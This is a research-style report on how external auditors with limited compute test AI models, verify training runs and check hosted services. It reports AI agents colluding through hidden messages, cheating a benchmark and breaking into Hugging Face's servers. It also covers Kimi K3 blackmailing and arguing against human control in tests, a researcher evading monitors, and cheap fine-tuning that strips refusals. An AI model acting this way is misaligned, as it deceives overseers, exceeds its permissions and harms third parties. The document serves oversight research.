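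The security company Irregular, which worked with AISI on the puzzle experiments, proposes measuring *cost per success*, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This also gives a simple limit on what an auditor can claim. If each run costs c and n runs all fail, the success rate is probably below 3/n, so the expected cost per success is at least

c / (3/n) = cn/3.

The product cn is the auditor's total spending. An auditor who spends $50,400 on failed runs can therefore claim with 95% confidence that an attacker using the same method and token budget would spend at least $16,800 per success on average. To claim with the same confidence that the average is at least $1 million, the auditor would have to spend $3 million.

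Even this limit does not apply to an attacker with a larger token budget or a better method. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI cautioned that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

Auditors can save compute by running fewer tests where the answer is already clear. AISI has released a free tool, optstop, that ends a series of runs once the estimate is precise or stable enough. Auditors can also start with quick automated tests and run more compute-intensive ones only if the results are worrying. AISI described such a plan in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025, but did not know how often the quick tests would miss a dangerous ability. The later results on token budgets make this a serious concern for long tasks, because a quick test may stop before the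 model has time to succeed.

### OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning

An auditor with a large compute budget can also do more training. Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe an attacker who has technical skill, good training software and a large compute budget, for example millions of dollars' worth of processor time, but who cannot afford to train such a model from scratch. At the median H100 price used earlier, $1 million would rent about 1,500 H100s for a week, far more than a low-compute auditor has.

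The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with harmful requests, which cut its refusal rate to nearly zero without much damage to its other abilities. For biology, they then taught it to use a web browser while answering questions, and gave it public and internal datasets as well as laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted errors. For hacking, they trained it on 264 puzzles in a command-line environment, with a browser that blocked sites containing solutions. They held back the professional-level puzzles for the final test.

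They tested whether the resulting model reached OpenAI's "High" risk level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. They compared it with OpenAI's o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below that level.

In biology, the training raised many scores substantially. On long-answer questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model beat the expert baseline. The fine-tuned model did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse than o3 on the others. In separate tests with the nonprofit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3.

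Training the model for hacking achieved very little. Its score on professional puzzles rose by less than the margin of error, and every model scored zero on OpenAI's simulated networks unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues also tried training on a stronger model's successful solutions and having the model choose among several possible next steps, but no alternative added more than four percentage points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them.

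Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and adding the browser. A low-compute auditor could probably reproduce part of it, since removing refusals takes little compute and a browser is an ordinary tool, although OpenAI also trained the model to use it well. The additional training mainly made the negative result more convincing. If an auditor with one server fine-tuned the model and found no dangerous ability, a sceptic could reasonably object that an attacker with more resources would do better. This objection is weaker against OpenAI's result, because OpenAI used its best training methods.

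Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets were small, that their agents had only basic tools, and that they did not try to restore the dangerous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They also did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models, so the comparison probably understates what those models can do. Since nobody can recall published weights, the claim has to remain true as new training methods and tools appear.

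According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached "High" in either field. OpenAI also asked outside reviewers to examine the method. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed how OpenAI did the fine-tuning but did not assess the model's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should release it. Reviewing the design of a compute-intensive experiment takes little compute, but the reviewer has to rely on the developer for the results.

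### Checking a training run

Two proposals from 2023 would make process claims easier to confirm by having developers keep records that an outsider can check. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud propose that the developer hand over a transcript of the training run, including the data in order, the training settings and a series of *checkpoints*, which are copies of the model saved during training. The auditor can repeat the training from one checkpoint to the next and compare the result with the developer's copy. The auditor has to allow a small discrepancy because different processors round numbers differently.

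Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens takes about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, at six per parameter per token. If the developer saved 10,000 checkpoints, repeating the segment between two consecutive checkpoints would take 16 H100s about three days at a tenth of their rated speed and cost about $4,600. If a tenth of the segments were false, 29 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one, for about $133,000. If only 1% were false, the same chance would require about 300 checks, at nearly $1.4 million. Random checks are very unlikely to catch a developer who hid a few poisoned examples in a single segment.

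The records also require a lot of storage. A checkpoint with the information needed to resume training takes up about 840 gigabytes, so 10,000 of them need 8.4 petabytes. Saving only 1,000 reduces this to 840 terabytes, but each check then needs ten times as much compute and takes a month.

A poor auditor can do several other checks on the same records:

- They can compare the hashes of the data and checkpoints with hashes that the developer published during training, to make sure nobody has since replaced the files.
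- They can search the data for patients' records or other forbidden material. Ten trillion tokens are roughly 40 terabytes of text, which an ordinary server can read in a few hours from fast disks.
- They can subtract each checkpoint from the next and look for unusually large changes, then spend their limited retraining budget on those segments.
- They can test whether the model had recently seen the listed data. Models temporarily become better at predicting text they have just trained on, and Choi and colleagues use this effect to check the transcript. Scoring a thousand passages of a thousand tokens at two checkpoints takes about 25 minutes on two H100s.

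The last check can expose a developer who lists data the model never saw. It is much less useful for finding a small amount of data that the developer left off the list, and someone concealing poisoned examples would leave them off.

Claims about training compute have a similar weakness. The auditor can count the parameters in the weight files and multiply by the number of training tokens, but the token count comes from the developer's records. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are processing, so that inspectors can later match the snapshots to the training runs the developer has declared. Inspectors would also have to track who owns the chips, because a developer could otherwise do undeclared training on chips they don't know about. Matching snapshots takes far less compute than training, but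 the scheme requires changes to the chips and cooperation from their owners.

### Apollo Research's case for assessing training runs

Records of training might also reveal problems that the finished model conceals. Apollo Research, which studies and tests for *scheming* (a model covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend), makes this argument about scheming models in *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026). It argues that evaluators can catch such a model unless it is both good at choosing when to misbehave and too obscure in its reasoning for anyone to predict what it would do in other situations.

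A finished model might meet both conditions even if earlier checkpoints did not. For example, a model might write openly during training that it is behaving well only to protect its goals, then stop writing this after further training while keeping the goals. Tests of the finished model would miss this scheming, however many tokens the auditor used. Apollo Research is very uncertain about how likely this scenario is. Scheming might also stay hidden throughout training, in which case earlier checkpoints would not help either.

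Apollo Research proposes three types of assessment. In *checkpoint evaluations*, the evaluator tests intermediate versions of the model. The developer can run a fixed set of tests and send back the answers, or let the evaluator test the checkpoints through an API and follow up on odd results. Testing twenty checkpoints takes about twenty times as much compute as testing one. If the developer runs the tests, an auditor with little compute can still read the answers and, given access to the same checkpoints, rerun a random sample of the tests.

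In *data inspections*, the evaluator examines the fine-tuning data, the tasks and scoring programs used in reinforcement learning, and the model's attempts at those tasks. A checkpoint evaluation can show that a model schemes in a test, but the evaluator needs the training records to tell whether it also schemed during training and was rewarded for it. The cause also matters because a faulty dataset is easier to fix than incentives spread across hundreds of tasks.

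*Process reviews* need hardly any compute. They rely on the developer's log of each problem it noticed during training and how it responded. A developer might repeatedly see alarming statements in the model's written reasoning and each time add training examples with more acceptable reasoning. Each correction may be sensible, but together they can teach the model to hide the warning signs. An auditor who sees only the finished model and its clean reasoning cannot know that this happened. Nobody has yet established how much of this correction is too much.

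The main obstacle is confidentiality. A developer can let evaluators analyse bulk data on its own computers and limit how much they copy out, but it can't make them forget a secret training method. Apollo Research therefore suggests starting with old training runs, or with the data between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently. Assessments can run during training, so they need not delay a release. Apollo Research plans to offer such assessments and so stands to benefit from the idea, but its point about missing evidence doesn't depend on who does the work.

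### Claims that depend on the deployed product

More compute also cannot replace access to the product that people use. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) specifies that its results do not apply to public use, because AISI disabled the safeguards against hacking before testing the models on Zero Energy. Running the test 10,000 times would have measured the underlying ability more precisely, but it would not have shown whether OpenAI's filters stop a customer from using that ability.

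Thesis9 notes that Zero Energy had no security staff watching for intruders and that a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. More runs under the same conditions could not show whether the models would escape detection on a defended network. AISI would need to add defenders to find out. It also plans to test separately whether a model can get in from outside and what it can do once inside.

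## Independent audits of models with published weights

Once a company has published a model's weights, anyone can test the model without asking permission. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) counts this among the benefits of open release, because regulators, researchers and civil society can compare the developer's claims with what the model does. But few of them own a machine that can run a model as large as Kimi K3, so most have to rent servers or pay a hosting company to run it. Auditors have done both, and the choice sometimes affected their results.

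### Government tests on rented servers

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, usually rents servers. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, and ran them on cloud servers with H200, B200 and B300 processors. CAISI did not query Z.ai's own service, and it warns that tests of that service might give different results, especially on security and safeguards.

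Because CAISI ran its own copy of the model, it had to make choices that a hosting company would otherwise have made. It used the 8-bit version of the weights instead of the 16-bit one because Z.ai seems to serve the 8-bit version. It also used a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics, since scores were 5–10% lower without it. To rule out a faulty installation, it reproduced Z.ai's published results on two benchmarks, because an auditor who skips this check cannot tell whether low scores come from a weak model or a bad configuration.

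CAISI's *Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) used the same approach to check a developer's claims about its model's ability. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's benchmarks, it was closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance, and some of the questions were not public. On a public software benchmark, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 79%. On PortBench, a private test of translating programs into other languages, the scores were 44% and 60%. An auditor who holds the weights can run private tests like this without revealing the questions to the developer.

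In November 2025 CAISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. According to CAISI's *Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* (2025), it was the most capable model from a Chinese developer at the time, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. Both models solved 40% of the hacking puzzles in the Cybench benchmark, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5. Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points about 26% of the time in Chinese, 7% in English, and very rarely in Spanish and Arabic, so an auditor who asked only in English would have missed most of the censorship. CAISI's summary does not specify where it ran the model. If it used a hosted service, a filter there could have affected this result by blocking political questions that the model itself would answer.

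In all of these tests, CAISI sent prompts and graded the answers, which an auditor with only API access can also do. Running the models itself let CAISI control the version and settings and keep the questions secret, but it did not use the weights to examine activations or retrain the models.

For some open-weight models, hosted services also make large test campaigns cheap. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) compares the cost of a 100-million-token attempt at its cyber ranges. At the developers' advertised prices, an attempt cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Supporting a claim that a model succeeds less than 1% of the time requires 300 failed attempts with no successes, which would cost $25,500, $13,800 and $357 respectively. UK AISI did not use the developers' own services for the open-weight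 models, so its actual costs may have differed. It also did little to adapt its setup to these models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. An auditor could use some of the savings to improve elicitation.

### Removing the refusals of Kimi K2.5

CAISI tested GLM-5.2's refusals only with prompts, and did not test a version with the refusals removed. It therefore describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. *An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5* (Yong, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning the Moonshot AI model reduced its refusals from 100% to 5%. The fine-tuning cost less than $500 and took about ten hours.

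A published model may refuse harmful requests as its developer claims, but those refusals do not protect against someone with $500 to spend on fine-tuning. One successful fine-tune is enough to show this, so an auditor with little compute can establish it as firmly as one with full compute. An auditor with only API access could not have run the experiment unless the service also offered fine-tuning.

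Auditors need separate tests of the model's knowledge and skills, such as those OpenAI ran on gpt-oss-120b, to measure how dangerous it became, because the fall in refusals does not measure this.

### Kimi K3 before its weights were public

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested the model and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23. The assessment therefore shows what two well-funded auditors could learn in a week without the weights.

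They gave the model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and measured how far it got towards a working attack on each. They also gave it ten attempts at The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated network, each limited to 100 million tokens.

| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the browser flaws | 32% | 24% | not given as one figure |
| Flaws for which the model gained full control | 0 of 41 | not given | 20 of 41 on average |
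| Average steps completed in the network | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the attack on the whole network in one of ten attempts. This shows that it can attack a small, weakly defended network on its own after someone has given it a way in. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of its success rate, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.5% to 39%. The assessment also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write attack code or break into the network. API access was enough for both findings, because each needed only recorded examples.

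The evidence about what Kimi K3 cannot do is weaker. If we treat the 41 flaws as a random sample of similar ones, zero successes are consistent with a success rate of up to 7%. UK AISI and CAISI ran only a selection of their cyber tests because of how the model was hosted, and their estimate of its overall hacking ability rests on the browser benchmark alone. They also could not find out what fine-tuning would add, although anyone could fine-tune the model a few days later.

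Even the comparison with GLM-5.2 has some uncertainty that the error bars do not cover. CAISI's report two weeks earlier scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on the same browser benchmark, not 24%. The difference between the scores is too small to change the ranking, but it is a third as large as the gap between the two models.

Freely available models soon became much better at hacking than they were when Chinese open-weight models were found to be well behind, though the gap in time between open and closed models changed little. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports on a successor whose weights Moonshot AI published in November. That model matched Anthropic's June 2026 model on three new cyber ranges with stronger defences than the earlier ones, though neither completed the hardest range.

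### Two ways of running Kimi K3

The government assessment covered only hacking. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested the model for honesty, manipulation, refusals and willingness to cause harm. Agarwal, who works at Anzen Research, compared two hosted versions of the model rather than running the weights on a rented server. One was Moonshot AI's own service, with the model's written reasoning switched on and Moonshot's filter active. The other was the official weights hosted by the company Together, with reasoning switched off and no filter.

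| Measurement | Moonshot AI's service | Official weights at Together |
|---|---|---|
| Resorts to blackmail in an invented scenario | 4% | 22–26% |
| Score on a test of honesty under pressure | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| Tries to persuade users towards undermining human control | 7% | 95% |
| Tries to persuade users towards plainly harmful acts | 0% | 58% |
| Refuses harmless prompts | 70% | 4% |
| Refuses unsafe prompts | 98% | 86.5% |

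Most of these differences are large enough to reverse a conclusion. An auditor who tested only Moonshot AI's service would describe a very cautious model that refuses too much and rarely manipulates anyone. Running the same tests at Together, the auditor would describe a model that seldom refuses harmless requests and will argue for almost anything. With 100 trials of the blackmail scenario on each version, chance alone would produce a gap this large in fewer than one in a thousand audits.

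Agarwal attributes separate effects to the filter and the reasoning, but the host, filter and reasoning all changed together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The refusals are the best evidence for the filter. Moonshot AI's service returned empty answers to 93% of the harmless items in a biology test, whereas a model usually writes something when it refuses. Empty answers might also have lowered the other rates, since a blank reply contains no lies or blackmail. A third run, with the official weights, reasoning on and no filter, would have largely separated these effects. An auditor could easily add that run on a rented server or through any host that lets users turn the reasoning on.

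Kimi K3 often stated that it was being tested, regardless of the setup. Agarwal found such a statement in all 100 transcripts from Moonshot AI's service, while two language models used as graders found it in 93 and 73. Kimi K3 named the exact test in 42 of the transcripts. At Together, it recognised the blackmail test 91% of the time. Neither version therefore gives a good estimate of how often Kimi K3 would blackmail someone in real use.

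The exact figures warrant some caution. The main text presents 22% and 26% as the results of two ways of grading the Together version, but an appendix labels them as the spread between the two services. Agarwal also did not publish the answers to individual questions for Kimi K3's knowledge tests, though he did for the comparison models.

While auditing Kimi K3, Agarwal used an OpenAI model to grade answers to questions about dangerous biology, and OpenAI cancelled his access for prohibited biological use. An auditor with a server could avoid this by grading with a second open-weight model, but would have to run that model too.

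### The gap between the file and the service

An auditor who rents a server knows which model file is on it, but one who pays a hosting company for answers has to trust the company about which model produced them. The company might be using a smaller model, an older version or a copy compressed to save memory. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) cites an earlier study by Gao and colleagues in which a third of the tested services for Meta's Llama models deviated from the reference weights.

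Hosts can deviate from a published model without being dishonest. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes complaints about poor benchmark scores for the company's open-weight models. Many came from wrong sampling settings, but when Moonshot tested a range of hosting companies, it also found widespread differences between their services and its own. It has released a set of tests that hosts can use to find such errors, including long mathematics problems that expose faults too subtle to show up in short answers. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each. An auditor with little compute could manage that, but it is a lot of work just to confirm that a host is running a model properly.

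An auditor who holds the weights can check a service more directly. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes an auditor who buys answers from a service, then runs the advertised model locally over the returned text to calculate how likely that model was to produce each token. The service does not have to reveal any probabilities. This suits an auditor with very little compute, because the local model only has to process the answers, not generate them. Even an auditor who loads Kimi K3 from disk a layer at a time could check a whole batch in a single pass. On a B300 server, the calculation for 1,000 answers of 500 tokens each would take about ten seconds.

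It is hard to tell which mismatches are suspicious, because an honest host may use a different temperature (the setting for how random the answers are), exclude unlikely tokens, or add hidden instructions, usually without documenting these changes. *API-TAIL* therefore argues that auditors should compare a service with the whole range of honest ways to run the model, rather than with one reference copy. A dishonest host may also substitute a cheaper model for only a small share of requests, so that most answers are still genuine.

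### Using facts that a model barely knows

An auditor without the weights can compare a suspect service with the developer's official one. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) does this with questions at the edge of a model's knowledge. It targets relays, which are companies that resell access to other companies' models.

An auditor can tell models apart by asking about moderately obscure facts, because a model answers such questions the same way repeatedly, often with a wrong answer that other models do not share. Common facts don't work because most models know them, and very obscure facts don't work because a model guesses and gives a different answer each time. When Fang and colleagues compared four models on moderately obscure facts, each repeated its own recorded answers 84% to 93% of the time, while the others gave those answers 44% to 79% of the time.

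The audit has three stages:

1. The auditor asks the official service to propose little-known numerical facts, then asks for each number again with different wording and settings. Only questions that always get the same answer are kept.
2. The auditor asks the official service all the remaining questions once more and counts how often it contradicts its recorded answers. From this count comes p₀, a 99% upper limit on the official service's rate of contradicting itself.
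3. The auditor asks the suspect service the same questions. If it contradicts k of n recorded answers, the auditor calculates the probability of at least k contradictions in n questions at a rate of p₀. Below 5%, the service fails.

For Claude Opus 4.6, the method kept 681 questions, and the official service gave contradictory answers to 4.3% of them. This gives a p₀ of about 6.4%, and a relay fails if it contradicts about 56 or more answers (just over 8%). The margin protects honest relays from false alarms, which would amount to accusations of fraud.

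In tests on 16 models, the method detected all 155 substitutions that would have made commercial sense. It raised no false alarms on the 16 genuine services or in 28 later tests. These 44 tests put the 95% upper limit on the false-alarm rate at 6.6%. Substitution is harder to detect when the relay diverts only some requests. After two rounds of questions, the method caught 95% of these cases only if the relay diverted at least 15% to 55% of requests, depending on how similar the two models were.

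Fang and colleagues then tested 28 services on six relay platforms and found 7 inconsistent with the official versions. Two of the seven were close to the threshold, so the evidence against them is weak. Others were far over it. One platform's Claude Opus 4.6 contradicted 48% of the recorded answers and its Claude Sonnet 4.6 contradicted 44%, compared with 4.3% and 1.3% for the official services. Six of the seven inconsistent services were for Claude models. On seven platforms that sold Claude Opus 4.6 at two prices, the cheaper version failed on five platforms and the more expensive version failed on one. Substitution to save money would produce this pattern, but the test cannot establish the cause.

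An audit is cheap enough to repeat every day. The most expensive model Fang and colleagues tested, GPT-6 Astra, cost about $0.67 per audit. Preparing the questions costs extra, but the auditor can reuse them as long as the official version stays the same. In one run, they prepared questions for six leading models for $7.07 in total.

A safety auditor needs to know more than a customer who worries about being overcharged. KBF deliberately tolerates changes in hidden instructions, temperature and serving software, because honest relays make them. Such changes can affect safety results, as can switching off reasoning or removing a filter. A service that passes may run the right model in a configuration that behaves quite differently from the developer's. KBF also uses the official service as its reference, so it does not show whether that service runs the published weights. An auditor with the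 weights could check this by using their own copy as the reference.

### Proofs for a random sample of answers

A hosting company could also prove that it ran the right model. Proving this for every answer would be far too slow, so *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing it for a small random sample. The company first publishes a cryptographic commitment to its model, a fingerprint that fixes the weights without revealing them. With each answer, it also commits to a record of the scores from which it chose the tokens. The auditor sends questions that look like any other customer's and asks for a proof only after receiving the answers, when the company can no longer switch models.

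To produce the proof, the company reruns the question on the committed model at full precision and forces it to output the same tokens as the original run. It then proves how far the scores in the two runs differ. Rounding always causes some difference, but a compressed or substituted model produces large differences much more often. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the two runs differed substantially on 0.017% of tokens when the company was honest. This rose to 1.7% when the company used 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers, and to 11% when it substituted an 8-billion-parameter model.

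Suppose the company cheats on a fraction α of its answers and the test recognises a dishonest answer with probability d. The number of audited questions needed to catch it with 95% probability is

N = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − αd) ≈ 3/(αd).

This is another form of the 3/n bound from the section on mathematical limits. With α = 10% and d = 1%, the auditor needs about 3,000 questions. Guo and colleagues chose 1% to be cautious, since their test recognised between 1.3% and 10.3% of answers from the 8-bit models. It recognised at least 42% of answers from a substituted model, so about 70 questions would be enough in that case.

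The proposed audit would check 3,000 questions a day and allow up to three suspicious answers, to protect honest companies from false alarms. A company that cheats on 10% of its answers would then have at least a 30% chance of failing on any day, and would almost certainly fail within a month. The estimated false-alarm rate is below one in 100,000 per answer, but this is extrapolated from a few thousand honest answers, none of which the test flagged.

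Keeping the records slowed the service by at most 1%. Each proof took 400 to 900 times as long as the original answer. The time needed for 3,000 proofs is negligible for a company that handles billions of requests a day, but a small host with 100,000 requests a day would spend more time on those proofs than on answering all its customers. The prototype relied on a protected area inside an ordinary processor to produce the proofs, so the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

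All of this takes the auditor almost no compute but, unlike KBF, requires the company's cooperation. For an open-weight model, the company could commit to the published file in a way that anyone can check against their own download. An auditor could then test the file on rented servers and know that the hosted service runs the same weights, but would still need to test the service's filters separately.

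## External evaluations of closed models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the weights of their strongest models, so outsiders can examine only what the developer lets them see. In 2025 this usually meant sending prompts to an early version of a model. In 2026 a few evaluators also got internal logs, training records and interviews with staff. In their published accounts of this work, the evaluators do not report holding any closed model's weights on their own machines. A government institute may have done so under a confidential agreement, but all the published low-compute weight audits are of open-weight models.

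### Tests before release

In response to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), an AI-risk nonprofit, OpenAI wrote that it had given outside assessors early checkpoints of o3 and the final launch candidates. It listed the British and American government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as its partners.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the terms in more detail. For GPT-5, evaluators got early checkpoints and some of OpenAI's own test results. Those testing for hacking and biological risks could try the models with and without safety measures. Several others could read the raw *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, which can reveal sandbagging that isn't visible in the answer. This is much more access than an ordinary customer gets, but it does not include recording activations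 or changing the weights.

In exchange, the evaluators accepted strict limits on what they could publish. Excerpts from OpenAI's contract require its written approval before any publication and treat the outputs of unreleased models and the contract's own terms as confidential. OpenAI says that it reviews publications to protect confidential information and check facts, and that sensitive access requires strict security. It offers to pay evaluators regardless of their findings.

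METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, though it accepts free access and tokens. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists eleven model evaluations from 2025 and 2026. All eight evaluations of closed models were done in partnership with the developer. The other three had no company involvement and covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone could download.

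Most of the conclusions evaluators could draw from this kind of access were existence claims, which say that a model can do a particular thing. For example, AISI found that GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards off, can break into Zero Energy. After about a week with the hosted version of Kimi K3, AISI and CAISI found that it can take over a small network.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which draws on Apollo's work with OpenAI, reports that as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour what the grader prefers over what the user asked for. An evaluator has to compare versions of a model from different stages of training to see such a trend, so the finished weights alone are not enough.

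### METR's Frontier Risk Report

In February and March 2026, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including unreleased ones. It published the results in May as its first *Frontier Risk Report*, which its *Progress Report* (2026) summarises. METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a *rogue deployment*, a group of agents that runs on its own without anyone's knowledge or permission.

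METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company, or kept it going if the company seriously tried to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

The conclusion that agents could not hide a large deployment is an absence claim, and METR needed several kinds of evidence to support it. To measure the agents' ability, METR used six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges (one was to hack METR's own infrastructure) and information from the companies about how they use agents. The agents could finish software projects that take experts days or weeks if progress was easy to check. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent, which are the skills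 they would need to stay hidden.

To assess motive, METR relied largely on real incidents, some of which the companies had reported privately, and on cheating in its own tests. Agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to complete a hard task or appear to complete it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power. It relied little on benchmarks that measure how willing a model is to misbehave. An outsider with the weights of all these models could have run such benchmarks, but would not have had the companies' private incident reports.

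METR also tested whether the companies' safeguards would stop a misbehaving agent. One of its researchers, David Rein, spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing that role. He disabled or fooled the monitoring software with modest effort. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) lists some of the weaknesses he found, including overly broad permissions and unmonitored cloud jobs. However, the monitors did not cover his notes or brainstorming. An AI model has to do much of that thinking in its chain of thought, where METR believes the monitors would have caught it almost immediately.

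That argument fails if a model can plan an attack without writing anything down. METR used information about the models' designs to establish that none of the four companies' best models could reason through many steps without a chain of thought. It also measured how well models did on four benchmarks when they could not reason in writing. An auditor with the weights and little compute could check both. The files show how many layers a model has, which limits how many steps it can take in one forward pass. The auditor can also start the model's reply at the answer, so that it cannot reason first, and see how far its score falls.

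The companies also told METR that they had not deliberately trained the models' reasoning to look legible. This claim is about the training process, so an outsider would need the training records to confirm it.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The project used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

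METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate fell to 1.4 times when METR included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Access to the weights of Anthropic's models would have helped very little with these estimates, because they concern how a company works over time.

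Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic could also redact any non-public information from the published report. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

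Readers therefore have to take much of the result on trust. But METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to say whether they depended on redacted evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models in mid-July was low, but also finds that the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

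### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the model-hosting company. The agents were supposed to be working separately on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must attack a piece of software through one specified flaw. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model involved as an internal research prototype not intended for release, so a test of release candidates would not have included it.

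OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Their findings are in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers, and took no payment. OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought.

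They found that roughly 1,200 agents had discovered how to leave one another messages in a shared software store. An estimated 30–40% of the ExploitGym tasks are impossible to solve in the specified way, and agents given those tasks looked for ways to cheat. The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct answers, but believed that an automated grader would read their transcripts and disqualify them. OpenAI had no such check. About 700 agents went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly hoping to learn how the grader worked.

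The two sides had agreed on seven questions. The table shows what the investigators used to answer each one and what a copy of the main model's weights might have added.

| Question | Evidence used | What the weights might have added |
|---|---|---|
| Which models took part? | Transcripts and OpenAI's statements | A check that the named model wrote the transcripts |
| What were their instructions? | Transcripts | Nothing |
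| What did they do, and in what order? | Messages and transcripts | Nothing |
| What was their reasoning? | Raw chains of thought | Activations, to look for reasoning they did not write down |
| Did they conceal their actions? | Transcripts | Results from deception probes |
| Did they work together? | Messages traced to their writers | Nothing |
| Did the benchmark contribute? | Transcripts and facts about the tasks | Reruns of the model on solvable tasks |

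Most of the questions are about past events, so the investigators needed the logs to answer them. The weights would have been most useful for the last question, because the investigators could have changed the tasks and checked whether the agents still cheated. Query access would have been enough for that, but the investigators had neither the weights nor query access. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either.

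This investigation left out three further questions that METR had earlier proposed for such investigations. Outsiders who could run the model would have a good chance of making progress on whether the agents would do worse things in other circumstances. They would need logs from the rest of the company to find out whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, and training records to find out how the behaviour arose. The agreement also excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how the company planned to fix them.

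Reading the logs took a great deal of compute. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, and the investigators used about $400,000 in API credits to have AI agents analyse them. The same sum would rent the B300 server from the earlier examples for about seven months. The agents often made mistakes. They were also copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that some of them had misrepresented what they read. An investigator with an open-weight model on a separate server could have repeated part of the analysis as a check, if OpenAI had allowed this use of the data.

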